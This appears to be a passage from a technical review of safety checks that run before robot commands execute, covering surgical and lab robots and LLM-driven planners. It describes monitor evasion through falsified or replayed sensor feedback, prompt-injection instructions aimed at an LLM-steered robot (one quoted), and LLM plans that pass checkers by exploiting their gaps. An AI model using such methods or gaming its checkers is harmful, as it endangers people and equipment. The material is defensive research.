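The attacker could change a command after RAVEN II's software had checked it but before it reached the motors. Alemzadeh and colleagues therefore want the check to run as close to the motors as possible, immediately before the motors act on the command. An attacker would then have to compromise the hardware controllers, which are harder to reach than software on a networked computer.

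On RAVEN II, the last computer before the motor controllers is an 8-bit microcontroller with 128 kilobytes of flash memory, which might not solve the model's equations quickly enough. The team suggested doing the calculation on a custom trusted hardware module running in parallel with the control system, but did not build one. In their experiments, the detector worked with the control software, so the results show that the prediction is fast enough on an ordinary computer but do not test the recommended arrangement.

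A delay before a command runs can make it unsafe even without an attacker. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a stopped conveyor. A language model takes about a second to decide to restart it, and the command may then wait for a person to confirm it. Meanwhile, an operator pauses the line to clear a jam. The command is still valid in form, but it would now start the conveyor while somebody is working on it.

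They measured how often this happens when the last check uses a copy of the line's state, which lags slightly behind the controller's own record. They also tested two checks that the controller makes in the same cycle that starts the conveyor. The first lets the conveyor start only if the line is running. The second uses a version number that goes up whenever the line's state changes. Each command carries the number that was current when the earlier check approved it, and the controller refuses the command if the number has since changed.

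| Last check | Acted on a paused line | Acted after a pause and restart |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the line's state | 567 of 1,100 | 277 of 1,000 |
| Controller checks that the line is running | 0 of 1,100 | 285 of 1,000 |
| Controller checks the version number | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 |

The right-hand column covers commands that ran after an operator paused and restarted the line. The line is running by then, so the simpler check in the controller accepts the command. Whether the check should accept it depends on the factory. An operator who has just cleared a jam may have moved a part, which the planner did not account for.

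D'Agati and colleagues point out that the zeros follow from the design, because a controller that checks its own state in the same cycle cannot act on an outdated copy. The 567 failures were measured, but their proportion depends on when the experimenters paused the line. On one test system, pauses that came 6 to 16 milliseconds after the command led to failures at least half the time. With a wide-area network between the machines, the vulnerable period began at about 160 milliseconds. All the controllers were software, and the tests used no physical conveyor.

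A version check can also block valid commands. When the version number covered everything the controller knew, changes in unrelated values blocked between 37% and 100% of valid commands, but when it covered only the line's state, none were blocked. The designer therefore has to work out which facts each command depends on, and the check misses changes to any fact left out. When D'Agati and colleagues left the line's state out of a command's conditions, the system released that command after every pause, until they added a rule requiring that condition.

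The state from which the simulation starts can cause the same problem. If the arm has since moved from that state, the robot will follow a path that nobody checked. *LabApprentice* (2026), a system in which an AI agent operates a laboratory robot, compares the assumed starting position with the arm's actual joint angles and refuses the movement if they differ by more than 2 degrees. Requiring an exact match would be too strict because measured angles always vary a little.

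Even a check immediately before execution only covers the command, while the arm's actual movement may differ slightly. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes a robot that had to stay 50 millimeters away from a device that was not its target. A filter adjusted the commands, and every commanded position stayed at least 50.00 millimeters away. But the arm followed its commands with a short delay and came as close as 49.04 millimeters, which an extra margin of 1 millimeter would have covered. In two other cases, the arm reached the 50-millimeter boundary while the commanded position was still about 61 millimeters from the device. The system withdrew the arm because it was also monitoring the measured position, whereas a check on the commands alone would have shown about 11 millimeters to spare.

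### Falsified feedback

Measuring the arm's position helps only if the measurement is genuine. Suppose an attacker makes a surgical robot report that its instrument is 3 millimeters to the left of where it is. An automatic controller will move the instrument 3 millimeters to the right to correct the supposed error. The command is ordinary, and a simulation that starts from the false position will predict a safe result. The attacker has corrupted the starting state *x̂*(0), so the error bound no longer holds.

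In the Stuxnet attack, malware changed the commands of industrial controllers while playing back earlier, normal sensor readings to the operators.

*Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (Zhang, Afroze and colleagues, 2026) states that the RAVEN II detectors from 2016 and 2020 do not protect against this, because they monitor commands and the false data travels in the other direction. The researchers investigated how small a falsification a monitor could detect. They altered public recordings from a physical RAVEN II, which include measurements from accurate external sensors, and did not attack a running robot. When they altered commands, they also had to estimate how the arm would have responded, using a model fitted to the recordings.

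The researchers tested two comparisons between signals that should agree. The first compares the reported movement with the motor torque. It detected false position reports once the error at the instrument's tip reached 0.81 millimeters, but it could not detect altered torques, because the arm actually moves as the altered torque dictates. The second compares the reported position with the position that the controller requested. It detected altered torques at 0.53 millimeters, but it detected altered position requests only at 2.85 millimeters, well above the 1 millimeter that the researchers treat as the largest clinically acceptable deviation. The arm follows a false request just as closely as a real one, so the two positions differ only briefly. Improving the robot's position control would make this kind of tampering even harder to detect.

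The team also trained a neural network to score each 227-millisecond window of data. When false position reports shifted suddenly by 0.14 millimeters, the network scored an altered window higher than a normal one 90% of the time. A gradual shift had to reach 1.30 millimeters for the same result. The data therefore contain useful information, but this level of accuracy is not enough for a usable alarm. The monitor scores about 15,850 windows per hour of surgery, so even a 0.1% false alarm rate would mean about 16 false alarms an hour. When Zhang and colleagues fixed an acceptable alarm rate in advance, the network could not reliably detect any of the patterns they tried.

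Very slow changes are even harder to detect. In one recording, the reported angle of a joint drifted by 0.8 degrees over six hours while the robot carried a 500-gram load. There was no attack, and the researchers attribute the drift to stretching in the robot's cables. The change in each short window was thousands of times smaller than the normal variation, so no threshold on a single window could have caught it. Comparing readings with an external sensor over several hours, and checking whether another pair of motors on the same cable path also showed signs of stretching, could detect a false drift of 0.65 millimeters. An attacker who knew about this relationship could falsify both sets of motor readings to match.

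The neural network took 0.662 milliseconds per window on the robot's control computer, about 60 times as long as the 2016 model took per step. It also raises an alarm only after the false readings have arrived. A surgeon watching the video may notice an arm moving wrongly, but an autonomous robot has no such backup. All the recordings came from a robot under a surgeon's control, so the study did not test autonomous robots, for which false feedback would be most dangerous.

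Some falsified feedback cannot be detected from the robot's own signals. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, describes how Kwon and Ueda derived the mathematical conditions for a perfectly undetectable attack on a remotely operated arm and confirmed that it was feasible over a link between the United States and Japan. The survey also reports that standard detectors, which look for differences between predicted and measured values, catch only 35% to 75% of falsifications at a 5% false alarm rate.

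A sensor that the attacker does not control can help expose false readings. In *ViSTR-GP*, Aftabi, Samaha and colleagues (2025) placed a camera above an industrial robot, independent of the robot's controller. Their software estimates the joint angles from the video and compares them with the angles that the robot reports. To test it, the researchers replayed old readings while the arm deviated from its normal path by less than a centimeter. The camera system detected this earlier than the three other methods they tried, especially when the deviation was smallest. It works during the movement and does not block commands beforehand, but a checker could use the same comparison to confirm the robot's position before starting a simulation.

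### RABIT's rules

In a research laboratory, honest mistakes are a more immediate problem than malicious commands. RABIT's chemistry laboratory is the Hein Lab at the University of British Columbia, where the robot arm works with a dosing device, a hotplate, a centrifuge and other machines. Researchers and students control the machines with short Python scripts that they often change. The dosing device's glass door broke several times because a programmer forgot to include the command to open it.

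Wattoo and colleagues took RABIT's rules from three sources. They looked for patterns in three months of recorded commands from the laboratory, asked the chemists what worried them, and collected the checks that programmers had already written into their scripts. If a pattern in the recordings conflicted with what the chemists said, the chemists' version became the rule.

This produced 11 general rules and 4 local ones. The general rules should apply in most laboratories. For instance, a device's door must not close while the arm is inside, and the arm can pick something up only if its gripper is empty. A machine should start heating or shaking only when it holds a non-empty container, and its temperature or stirring speed must stay below a set threshold.

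The local rules apply only to the Hein Lab. One requires a container to receive its solid before its liquid. The others concern the centrifuge: the container must hold both a solid and a liquid, it must have a stopper, and a red dot on the centrifuge must face north. Another laboratory might have good reasons to add the liquid first, so copying these rules would cause false alarms there.

RABIT stores a rule as a precondition, which must be true before an action, or a postcondition, which must be true after it.

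| Action | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm into a device | The device's door is open | The arm is inside the device |
| Pick up a vial | The gripper is empty | The gripper is holding a vial |

To avoid writing separate conditions for every machine, Wattoo and colleagues sorted the equipment into containers, robot arms, dosing systems, and "action devices" that heat, stir or shake. Each laboratory describes its machines in a configuration file. People still have to translate the rules into this form by hand, though *LabGuard* (2026) tries to automate this step for rules written in ordinary language.

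### How RABIT checks a command

RABIT runs on the laboratory computer, where the Python scripts run, and leaves the arm's own controller unchanged. A tracing program intercepts every device command in a script and passes it to RABIT before it reaches the machine. RABIT first asks all the devices for their current state, and then repeats these steps:

1. Take the next command and compare its preconditions with the current state. If any of them is false, stop the experiment and alert the user.
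2. If the command moves an arm and a simulator is available, simulate the path. If the arm would hit something, stop and alert the user.
3. Work out the expected state from the command's postconditions.
4. Carry out the command.
5. Read the actual state from the devices. If it differs from the expected state, stop and report a malfunction.
6. Use the actual state as the starting point for the next command.

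RABIT starts each check from fresh readings but does not look further ahead in the script. If the final step contains a mistake, RABIT stops the experiment only at that step, after the experiment has used up the chemicals. Checking the whole sequence, as in the Beagle 2 prototype, could find some of these mistakes before the experiment starts.

For the second step, the team extended URSim, a simulator for the laboratory's UR3e robot arm. URSim models the arm accurately, but it leaves out the other machines and ignores collisions with the walls or the platform the arm stands on. The team added each machine as a box. While the simulated arm moves, the program repeatedly compares the arm's position with the boxes and raises an alert if the arm is about to hit one.

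*LabEvolver* similarly checks whether each action is well formed, fits the current stage of the experiment and is physically possible. Unlike RABIT, it also writes a description of the problem, which a language model uses to make a new plan.

### Sixteen deliberate bugs

A violation that RABIT missed could have broken an expensive machine if the team had tested it on the real equipment. They instead built a testbed with two cheaper robot arms, a ViperX and a Ned2, and cardboard or toy stand-ins for the other machines. *Robotic Arm Testbed*, a page from Systopia, the research group that built the testbed, lists three experiments it can run. In the simplest, one arm takes a vial to be dosed and shaken. The second adds a step in which the other arm takes the vial to a hotplate. In the third, both arms move at once in separate areas.

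The team first broke each rule deliberately, in the simulator or on the testbed, and RABIT detected every violation. This shows that they had programmed the rules correctly, but it is weaker evidence that RABIT would catch mistakes nobody had anticipated. So they asked a colleague to edit the scripts as an inexperienced programmer might. The colleague could delete commands, reorder them or enter wrong values, but could not touch the equipment. The colleague made 16 potentially unsafe changes.

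RABIT initially caught 8 of the 16 bugs. After the team modified it, it caught 12 without the simulator and 13 with it. The table below shows how serious the bugs were and how many the modified version caught without the simulator.

| Possible damage | Bugs | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wasted chemicals | 3 | 1 |
| Broken glassware | 1 | 1 |
| Damage to walls, platform or cheap objects | 6 | 4 |
| Damage to expensive equipment | 6 | 6 |

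In one of the initial misses, the colleague changed a single number, lowering the arm's pickup height for a vial from 0.10 to 0.08. RABIT would have stopped the arm if the gripper had been empty, but the gripper was holding a vial, which extended below it and hit the platform before RABIT raised an alert. The model included the arm's dimensions but not the vial's. The team corrected this by adding the vial to the arm's shape.

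Collisions between the two arms were harder to prevent. Each arm used its own coordinate system, so RABIT could not determine whether a position given for one arm was close to the other. The team tried converting both to a shared system, but the converted positions were wrong by 3 centimeters on average, partly because the cheap arms were imprecise. A margin of 3 centimeters or more around each arm would have ruled out a lot of useful movement in a small workspace, so the team added rules that don't need a shared system. The first option is to let one arm move only while the other is parked, with RABIT treating the parked arm as a box. The second option is to divide the workspace between the arms with an imaginary wall. Both options make the arms less useful together because they can't work in the same place at the same time.

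RABIT also failed to detect when the arm continued the experiment without a vial. In one bug, the script left out the command to pick up the vial. The same thing could happen if the gripper's open and close commands were in the wrong order. The rules cover whether the gripper is holding something, but RABIT could not check this because the arm had no pressure sensor and there was no camera. More simulation would not help, because the simulator would need the same missing information.

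The bug that only the simulator caught was a command to move to a height far beyond the ViperX's reach. When the colleague entered it, the arm skipped the command without reporting an error and went on to the next one. If the skipped position was meant to steer the arm around an obstacle, the arm may hit the obstacle as it moves straight from the previous position to the next. RABIT raised an alert when the team replayed the situation in the simulator. The Ned2 arm did not have this problem because its software reports an error and stops if it cannot work out a path.

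RABIT's first result, 8 of 16 bugs detected, is the best guide to how it would handle new mistakes. The later results of 12 and 13 came from rerunning the same bugs after the team had studied the misses, so they mainly show that some of the misses were easy to fix. All 16 bugs also came from one person on one testbed. Wattoo and colleagues warn readers not to treat the detection rate as the likelihood of catching unsafe behavior in practice.

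The tests of RABIT produced no false alarms, unlike those of the surgical robot's detector. Most of RABIT's rules concern clear facts, such as whether a door is open, which the devices report directly. The surgical detector had to decide from noisy estimates whether a movement was too fast, so no threshold separated all the dangerous movements from the safe ones.

### RABIT in the working laboratory

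Without the simulator, RABIT added about 0.03 seconds (1.5%) to each command. With the simulator, it added about 2 seconds (112%). Most of this delay came from the simulator's graphical interface, which ran in a virtual machine and was called up for every collision check. Wattoo and colleagues considered the delay acceptable for testing and planned to bypass the interface in normal use. They did not report how long a check takes without the interface, so 2 seconds is a poor estimate of the time the simulation itself takes.

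In the Hein Lab, one researcher tried RABIT after half an hour of training. The researcher took about three hours to enter the equipment details, and the team then spent another four hours correcting them. One location had a minus sign instead of a plus. An error like this puts a machine in the wrong place in RABIT's model, so RABIT could approve a path that runs into the real machine. The researcher then tried several unsafe actions, such as reaching too low for a vial or dosing more solid than it could hold, and RABIT stopped all of them.

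The researcher said they could not have set up RABIT without help, and that boxes fit some machines poorly, such as the rounded centrifuge. A box that is too big blocks safe movements, and one that is too small leaves part of the machine unprotected. The researcher would recommend the current version for training new students and for setting up or changing experiments, but thought it would have to become more adaptable before it could supervise complete experiments.

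Wattoo and colleagues also visited the Berlinguette Lab, a materials laboratory at the same university, to see whether the rules would work there. Most of its machines fitted RABIT's categories, but some could do several things at once, which RABIT could not represent. The staff wanted better protection for people as well as equipment, but RABIT has no rules about people nearby and no sensors to detect them. The laboratory had stopped using its own safety sensors because of malfunctions and frequent false alarms.

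## Benchmarks of pre-execution checks for robots driven by language models

RABIT and LADEE's flight rule checker check commands that a person wrote and could have tried out beforehand. A robot driven by a large language model gets a new plan for every request, so nobody can test its plans in advance. Testing the model on similar requests is only of limited help. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defenses, cites research in which a robot could behave differently if the user said "grab" the red ball instead of "pick up". The safety of a command also depends on where the robot is. Moving forward is harmless in an empty room but may be disastrous near a cliff, so a filter that checks only the words, as a chatbot's does, cannot determine whether a command is safe.

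Huang and colleagues sort the defenses into ten families. Some are meant to make the language model more reliable, for example by adding safety instructions to its prompt or having a second model review its plans. Others put a fixed check between the model and the motors. These checks differ mainly in how much of the physical world they represent. One may track only facts such as whether a door is open, while another simulates every joint of an arm.

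### SafeGate's screening of requests and plans

SafeGate examines the request before anyone has written a plan. GPT-4o receives the command, a description of the scene, the robot's abilities and whatever is known about the user. It then looks for hazards at three levels (the task itself, the surroundings and the user) and in four categories: physical, psychological, operational, and harm that appears only after the task is finished, such as an object left where somebody will trip over it. SafeGate tries to match each hazard to a template in a library that Obi and colleagues wrote, based on the ISO 13482 safety standard. From there, fixed logic decides:

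1. Reject the command if it involves a severe hazard that nothing can prevent, such as throwing a knife at a person.
2. Ask a person if a severe hazard might not be preventable, if no template fits, if a critical fact is missing, or if GPT-4o was unsure about a critical hazard.
3. Otherwise, authorize the command.

The templates for an authorized command supply its safety contract. The contract contains invariants that must hold throughout the task, guards that must hold before a particular action, and abort conditions that stop the robot. After the planner writes a plan, SafeGate steps through it symbolically. After each action, it updates a list of facts, such as what the robot is holding and which doors are open, and checks the list against the contract. If the planner cannot repair a faulty plan within a limited number of attempts, SafeGate rejects the command. While the robot works,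 a monitor repeats the checks around each action. If the monitor halts the robot, the planner cannot override it.

Obi and colleagues tested the first three stages, up to the gate's decision, on 230 written commands. They compared SafeGate with two language models that judged each command directly, and with SELP and RoboGuard, two earlier systems that check robots against stated constraints. The published rates imply 83 safe commands, 100 unsafe ones and 46 ambiguous ones, a total of 229 rather than 230.

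| Checker | Safe commands authorized (of 83) | Unsafe commands authorized (of 100) | Ambiguous commands referred to a person (of 46) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 77 | 0 | 13 |
| GPT-4o alone | 43 | 0 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 10 | 0 | 33 |
| SELP | 71 | 26 | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 62 | 39 | Cannot defer |

SafeGate has the best result in the first two columns, though its lead over SELP on safe commands could be due to chance. Its result in the last column, for ambiguous commands, is much worse. It should have asked for more information about all 46, but it asked about only 13 and decided the other 33 without asking. SafeGate authorized none of the 100 commands labeled unsafe, but that count leaves out any ambiguous commands it authorized. Even for the unsafe commands, zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

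The comparison is also somewhat unfair to SELP, which assumes that the request is safe and focuses on the plan. RoboGuard's results depend heavily on the test. Huang and colleagues report that it cut unsafe executions from over 90% to under 2.5% in its own evaluation. In a second experiment by Obi and colleagues, it authorized 28 of 30 hazardous tasks in simulated homes. Many of those hazards came from missing information or from the state in which the robot left the room, which RoboGuard's prewritten rules did not cover. SafeGate blocked all 30 tasks, but a checker that refuses every request would have achieved the same result.

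The team also ran SafeGate on a physical robot and reported, without giving numbers, that the contracts and monitor were useful. The hazard analysis needs GPT-4o, which runs on OpenAI's servers, so a robot that loses its connection cannot get a new request approved. The later checks are ordinary logic and could run on the robot.

### Laboratory rules translated into monitors

SafeGate's authors wrote their templates by hand. *LabGuard*, from June 2026, describes a system that starts from the sentences in laboratory manuals and translates them into rules a program can check. For a warning not to mix hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite (bleach), the translation has six parts:

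- the type of rule: chemical incompatibility
- the substances: hydrochloric acid and sodium hypochlorite
- the actions it covers: pouring, transferring and mixing
- the condition: the destination must not already contain an incompatible substance
- the severity: high
- the response: block the action

A compiler uses these parts to select a prewritten check from a library and configure it. It rejects any translation it cannot turn into a working check. While the robot works, the checks that cover its next action compare that action with the current state of the containers and can pass, change or block the action.

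*LabGuard* collected 203 rules and paraphrased them to make 812 training and test examples, which five people reviewed. The first of its three evaluation stages tested the translator on rules from sources it had not trained on. The translator combines a fine-tuned language model with 8 billion parameters and pattern matching for chemical names. It identified the right actions fairly well, with an F1 score of 79.4 out of 100, but reproduced the exact condition only 23% of the time.

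The paper's headline result, a fall in unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8%, comes from this stage. Both figures are for robots with monitors, so the result doesn't show the effect of adding monitors. The 39.5% figure used translations from the language model before fine-tuning, and the 23.8% figure used translations from the same model after fine-tuning. Simple pattern matching did better than the model before fine-tuning, at 34.2%.

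In the second stage, the team replayed 70 unsafe and 30 safe scenarios through monitors compiled from different translations.

| Source of the monitors | Unsafe scenarios caught (of 70) | Safe scenarios blocked (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | 34 | 9 |
| LabGuard's translator | 41 | 7 |
| Human annotations | 54 | 4 |

The last row separates two sources of error. Even with perfect translations, the monitors missed 16 unsafe scenarios because the library had no check for hazards such as a reaction that heats up. Somebody has to write new checks to reduce that number. The translator's mistakes account for 13 more misses, which better language models could reduce.

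The exact wording of the condition had surprisingly little effect on how many unsafe scenarios the monitors caught. When the translator had trained on rules from the same sources as the test, its conditions matched the correct ones far more closely, but the share of unsafe scenarios caught rose only from 58.2% to 58.6%. Once LabGuard has identified which actions a rule covers and which substances are involved, the prewritten check supplies most of what else the monitor needs.

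The third stage connected the monitors to a robot controller in LabUtopia, a simulated laboratory. The monitors intervened in at most 0.5% of steps and did not reduce task success. A separate test used a pouring task that the controller did badly. With all of LabGuard's modules, success rose from 10% to 40%, and violations fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per attempt. But the module that enforces limits on workspace, joints and speed cut violations to 0.9 by itself, and those limits are unrelated to translating chemistry rules. The team used no physical robot in any stage and states that the results do not establish safety in a real laboratory.

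### Running the plan in a digital twin

A symbolic checker records that a plate is in a machine but does not check whether the arm can put it there. PRISM and CoEnv, two systems from 2026, test this by running the plan in a digital twin, a simulation that matches a particular workspace.

In *PRISM* (Hsu, Setty and colleagues, 2026), language models write protocols for an automated biology laboratory at Argonne National Laboratory. The software that coordinates the real machines also runs a digital twin of the laboratory, sending the same commands to simulated machines. The twin reports in plain English any unexpected collisions, missing plates or positions that an arm cannot reach, and the language model revises the protocol and tries again.

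The main test was a protocol for PCR, a method of copying DNA. Five of the six models left out the steps to open the thermocycler and the plate reader before putting a plate in. GPT-5 got everything right the first time. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro needed a second run, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash needed a third, because they fixed a mistake only where the twin had reported it and left the same mistake elsewhere. These models are all from 2025, so the error rates are probably out of date.

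Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest model, also passed on its third run, but its protocol never removed the plate's seal, which had to come off for the plate reader to measure correctly. The twin does not model liquids, chemistry or biology, so the sealed plate caused no error. A human reviewer noticed the missing step. The team then ran a PCR protocol on the physical robots without intervention, and the samples amplified while the controls did not.

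*CoEnv* (2026) checks programs for two or three robot arms that share a table. It builds its twin from depth cameras around the workspace. A coding agent, Claude Code, writes a program for all the arms, runs it in the twin, and revises it up to 10 times. Before the real arms move, the software does a second check. For each short movement, it calculates every arm's swept volume, which is all the space the arm passes through. If two arms' volumes overlap, it discards the movement and plans again.

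The arms completed 35 of 50 real trials (70%) with the coding agent, and 25 of 50 when a language model instead chose one movement at a time in the same twin. No two arms collided in any of these 100 trials, but all of them used the swept-volume check, so it is hard to tell how many collisions it prevented. The check also compares the arms only with each other, so the twin is the only possible safeguard against hitting the table, the objects or a person nearby.

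On three of the tasks, *CoEnv* also compares its approach with an earlier system that monitors execution for failures and one that simulates a plan but does not keep revising it. The first succeeded 20% of the time and the second 40%, against 77% with repeated revision in the twin. Most failures with the coding agent happened early, often at the first grasp. The arms replay the program without correcting it as they go, so the gripper may miss an object that is slightly away from its position in the twin.

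The digital twins in PRISM and CoEnv run on computers outside the robots and have few explicit operating rules. PRISM's twin tests whether the machines can carry out a protocol, and CoEnv's tests whether a program completes its task. An operator who wanted to ban a feasible but undesirable action would therefore have to add a rule.

### One request through both checks

Obi and colleagues give the example command "bring the bottle from the fridge to the person in the bedroom". SafeGate responds with a question about what is in the bottle, because it could be water or something poisonous. In an invented continuation of this example, the user replies that it is water, and the planner generates a plan to drive to the fridge, open the door, take the bottle, drive to the bedroom and hand it over.

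The symbolic check tracks the plan's effects as a list of facts. After the second step the fridge door is open, and after the third the robot is holding the bottle. The door is still open at the end, so if the contract requires a closed fridge, the check returns the plan to the planner, which adds a step to close the door.

A physical simulation then runs the corrected plan in a model of the kitchen. The hand reaches the bottle, but the elbow hits the shelf above. The symbolic check could not have detected this, because the robot was at the fridge and the door was open, as the guard required.

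| Problem | Symbolic check | Physical simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows what is in the bottle | Asks the user | Misses it, since any liquid weighs about the same |
| The plan never opens the fridge | Catches it if a guard requires an open door | Catches it when the hand hits the door |
| The elbow hits a shelf | Misses it | Catches it |
| The plan leaves the fridge open | Catches it if the contract has that rule | Misses it, since nothing collides |

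PRISM's results fit this pattern. A rule that the lid must be open would have caught the closed thermocycler, and a rule that the reader accepts only unsealed plates would have caught the missing step. The twin also found plates turned the wrong way for a transfer, which a symbolic checker would miss unless its facts included orientation. RABIT combines the two methods on a small scale.

### A distance rule for move commands

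Some checks use geometry without a full simulation. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems*, tested one on a small wheeled robot that GPT-4o steers toward a target with three commands: move, turn and stop. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in every direction. If *l*(*θ*) is the distance at angle *θ* from the robot's heading, *d* is the length of the move and *D* is the required clearance, the robot may move only if

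*l*(*θ*) − |*d*| ≥ *D* for every *θ* between −*r* and *r*.

Suppose the nearest obstacle ahead is 900 millimeters away and *D* is 200 millimeters. A move of 600 millimeters passes because it leaves 300, but a move of 800 fails. After a failed check, GPT-4o gets up to three more attempts, with information about the earlier failures, before the mission ends.

The rule works as a very short simulation in which the robot drives straight and nothing else moves, so a moving obstacle can make an approved command unsafe. Turn and stop commands skip the check because the team considers them inherently safe, though stopping in another robot's path may not be safe.

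The experiments included malicious instructions, some crude ("proceed forward until you crash into an obstacle") and some subtle, such as an order to turn away on seeing the target. The Western Australian team reports a 325% improvement under attack. That figure averages the relative changes in several different kinds of measures, including distance traveled and the number of words the model processed. It also reflects the combined effect of the distance rule and two other defenses, a warning in the prompt and a memory of past commands. In tests on a physical Pioneer robot in a single static layout, a score for mission progress rose from 0.36 to 0.50 under crude attacks and from 0.25 to 0.32 under subtle ones. These trials compared runs with and without the secure prompt, and none of the results isolates the effect of the distance rule.

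A distance rule also cannot detect that an attacker has changed the robot's goal, because a robot can turn away from its target and fail its task while keeping a safe distance from everything.

A more recent geometric filter, *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), applies the idea to robot arms. It encloses the gripper and each object in an ellipsoid and makes the smallest change to the proposed movement that keeps the gripper's ellipsoid from touching an obstacle's. If no change can prevent contact, it triggers an emergency stop.

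### Shared mistakes between planner and checker

The main objection to these systems is that the same language model may write the plan and also list the hazards or interpret the rules. If the planner doesn't know that a chemical is dangerous, a checker that relies on the same model probably doesn't either. Huang and colleagues make this criticism of language models that review other models' plans, since the reviewers tend to come from the same model family as the planners.

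SafeGate's gate is deterministic, but it can act only on the hazards that GPT-4o lists. It refers hazards without a template to a person. If GPT-4o misses a hazard, no rule applies, and the gate authorizes the command by default.

The 230-command benchmark provides little evidence of how often such shared mistakes would happen. Neither SafeGate nor GPT-4o alone authorized any of the 100 unsafe commands, so GPT-4o either recognized the dangers or was cautious enough to withhold authorization anyway. SafeGate's structure mainly let more safe commands through, 77 instead of 43, but it asked about far fewer ambiguous ones. A test of shared mistakes would need commands whose danger GPT-4o misses when it writes the plan.

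LabGuard translates its rules in advance, so people can more easily find and correct translation mistakes before a robot uses the rules. These mistakes matter, since 13 scenarios were lost because of them. Machine-checked monitors would not catch them, because the proof covers only whether the code matches the formula, not whether the formula states the rule correctly. LabGuard's experiments also do not test for shared mistakes, because the controller was a policy trained on demonstrations and no language model wrote its plans.

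The most direct evidence comes from PRISM. Hsu and colleagues turned off the digital twin, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a plan that would put two plates in the same plate reader, and asked it to check its own work. It noticed the conflict and moved the first plate to a shared transfer position. On a second review, it noticed that the plate now blocked that position and moved it again. It then declared the protocol correct, although the arm would still push plates into machines with closed lids and hold some plates the wrong way round. The twin would have stopped the protocol at these points. This was only one model and one protocol, but it shows that a model reviewing its own plan can track where the plates are and still miss the lids and angles.

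A simulator helps here because its collision geometry does not come from the language model. However, language models have begun to help build simulators too. In *CoEnv*, GPT-5.6 Sol plans the task and also tells similar objects apart when the system builds the twin. If it confuses two cubes, the plan and the twin will match, but both will be wrong. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar dependence outside robotics, in a machine that winds thin film between rollers. One language model agent fits a simulation to the machine's data, and another proposes changes to the machine's controller. Each change must pass fixed tests in the simulation before it reaches the hardware, including a run with altered physical parameters to allow for errors in the simulation.

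A model that keeps revising its plan until the checker accepts it may accidentally end up with a plan that exploits a gap in the checker. Flash-Lite's sealed plate passed this way, which is why PRISM still has a person review each protocol.

Where a fixed check runs also matters. Huang and colleagues describe an attack on the network between a robot and a language model in the cloud, in which the attacker replaces a command to stop cleaning with one to continue. Only a check that runs on the robot could catch the replacement.

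### Learned world models as the simulator

Many newer robots have no written plan to check because they use a vision-language-action policy, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements, typically a fraction of a second or a few seconds at a time. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports that adding a safety rule to the instruction can have little effect on what the policy does.

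A checker for such a robot has to predict what each movement will do. A physics simulator can do this if it has an accurate model of the scene, which is hard to get in an ordinary room. A learned world model, a neural network trained on recorded data to predict what happens next, could work from camera images alone.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* goes furthest in this direction. Its filter takes the rule in ordinary language, and a neural network estimates whether the proposed action obeys it. If the action seems to break the rule, a second learned policy takes over. No part of this decision is deterministic, so the objection about shared mistakes applies to all of it.

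In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026), a policy proposes 8 or 16 movements, and a learned world model ranks them by predicted progress and risk. A fixed check then removes every movement that breaks the robot's geometric or mechanical limits, regardless of rank. If none is left, the robot stops, backs up, tries new proposals, or calls a person. A bad prediction can therefore make the robot choose a worse movement, but never one that the fixed check forbids.

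In simulation, adding the world model to the fixed check raised task success by 7 percentage points over 600 episodes. The share of collisions that the model failed to predict fell from 21% to 14%. Zhong and colleagues describe this comparison as "at matched recall", which is puzzling because recall, the share of collisions predicted, must rise when the share missed falls. A model that misses 14% of collisions would still be a poor checker without the fixed rules.

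Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, tested whether a learned model could replace a simulator. The policy proposed 16 movements, and a filter had to find a safe one. A run counted as unsafe if, for example, the robot pushed the wrong object by more than 5 millimeters or pressed with more than 200 newtons. Bolla first used the simulator as the world model, so its predictions were exact. With one policy on a set of long household tasks, the share of safe runs rose from 70.5% to 94.0%, while task success fell from 88.0% to 83.0%. Across the two main benchmarks, LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus, the share of safe runs rose by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points.

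The learned models did much worse. The best of them gave a dangerous case a higher risk score than a safe one 86% of the time when the cases came from different moments, but only about 55% of the time when it compared the 16 movements proposed at the same moment. Guessing would give 50%. A model that was given the scene but not the proposed movement also reached 86%. The models had apparently learned that a gripper close to a cup is risky, but not which movements would knock the cup over.

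A model that can only recognize risky scenes could slow a robot down or call for help, but it could not tell a good command from a bad one. Video prediction did no better. One model's forecasts of where disturbed objects would end up were typically off by 6.5 millimeters, while assuming that the objects never moved gave an error of 5.8 millimeters. Bolla cautions that the critics had little relevant training data, since only 1,641 of 46,202 training decisions offered both safe and unsafe movements.

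Even the exact simulator depends on accurate object positions. When Bolla shifted the objects in the simulator's copy of the scene by a typical 3.2 millimeters, the filter lost 70% of its safety gain on one set of tasks and 34% on another. The median error can also be a misleading measure of accuracy. A program that read positions from camera images had a median error of only 0.56 millimeters, but one reading in ten was off by at least 3.4 millimeters, and the filter performed worse with these readings than with random errors of a similar median. The error bound in the theory therefore has to cover the worst case.

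Much of the benefit came from two simple fallbacks, lifting the arm and lifting it away from the nearest object. Bolla added them because, on one set of tasks, all 64 of the policy's proposals were unsafe in 43% of the decisions where its first choice was unsafe. Trying the fallbacks whenever the first choice looked unsafe, without ranking the other proposals, came within 0.8 to 3.5 points of the full filter's safety rate. This method still used the exact simulator to compare the first choice with the fallbacks.

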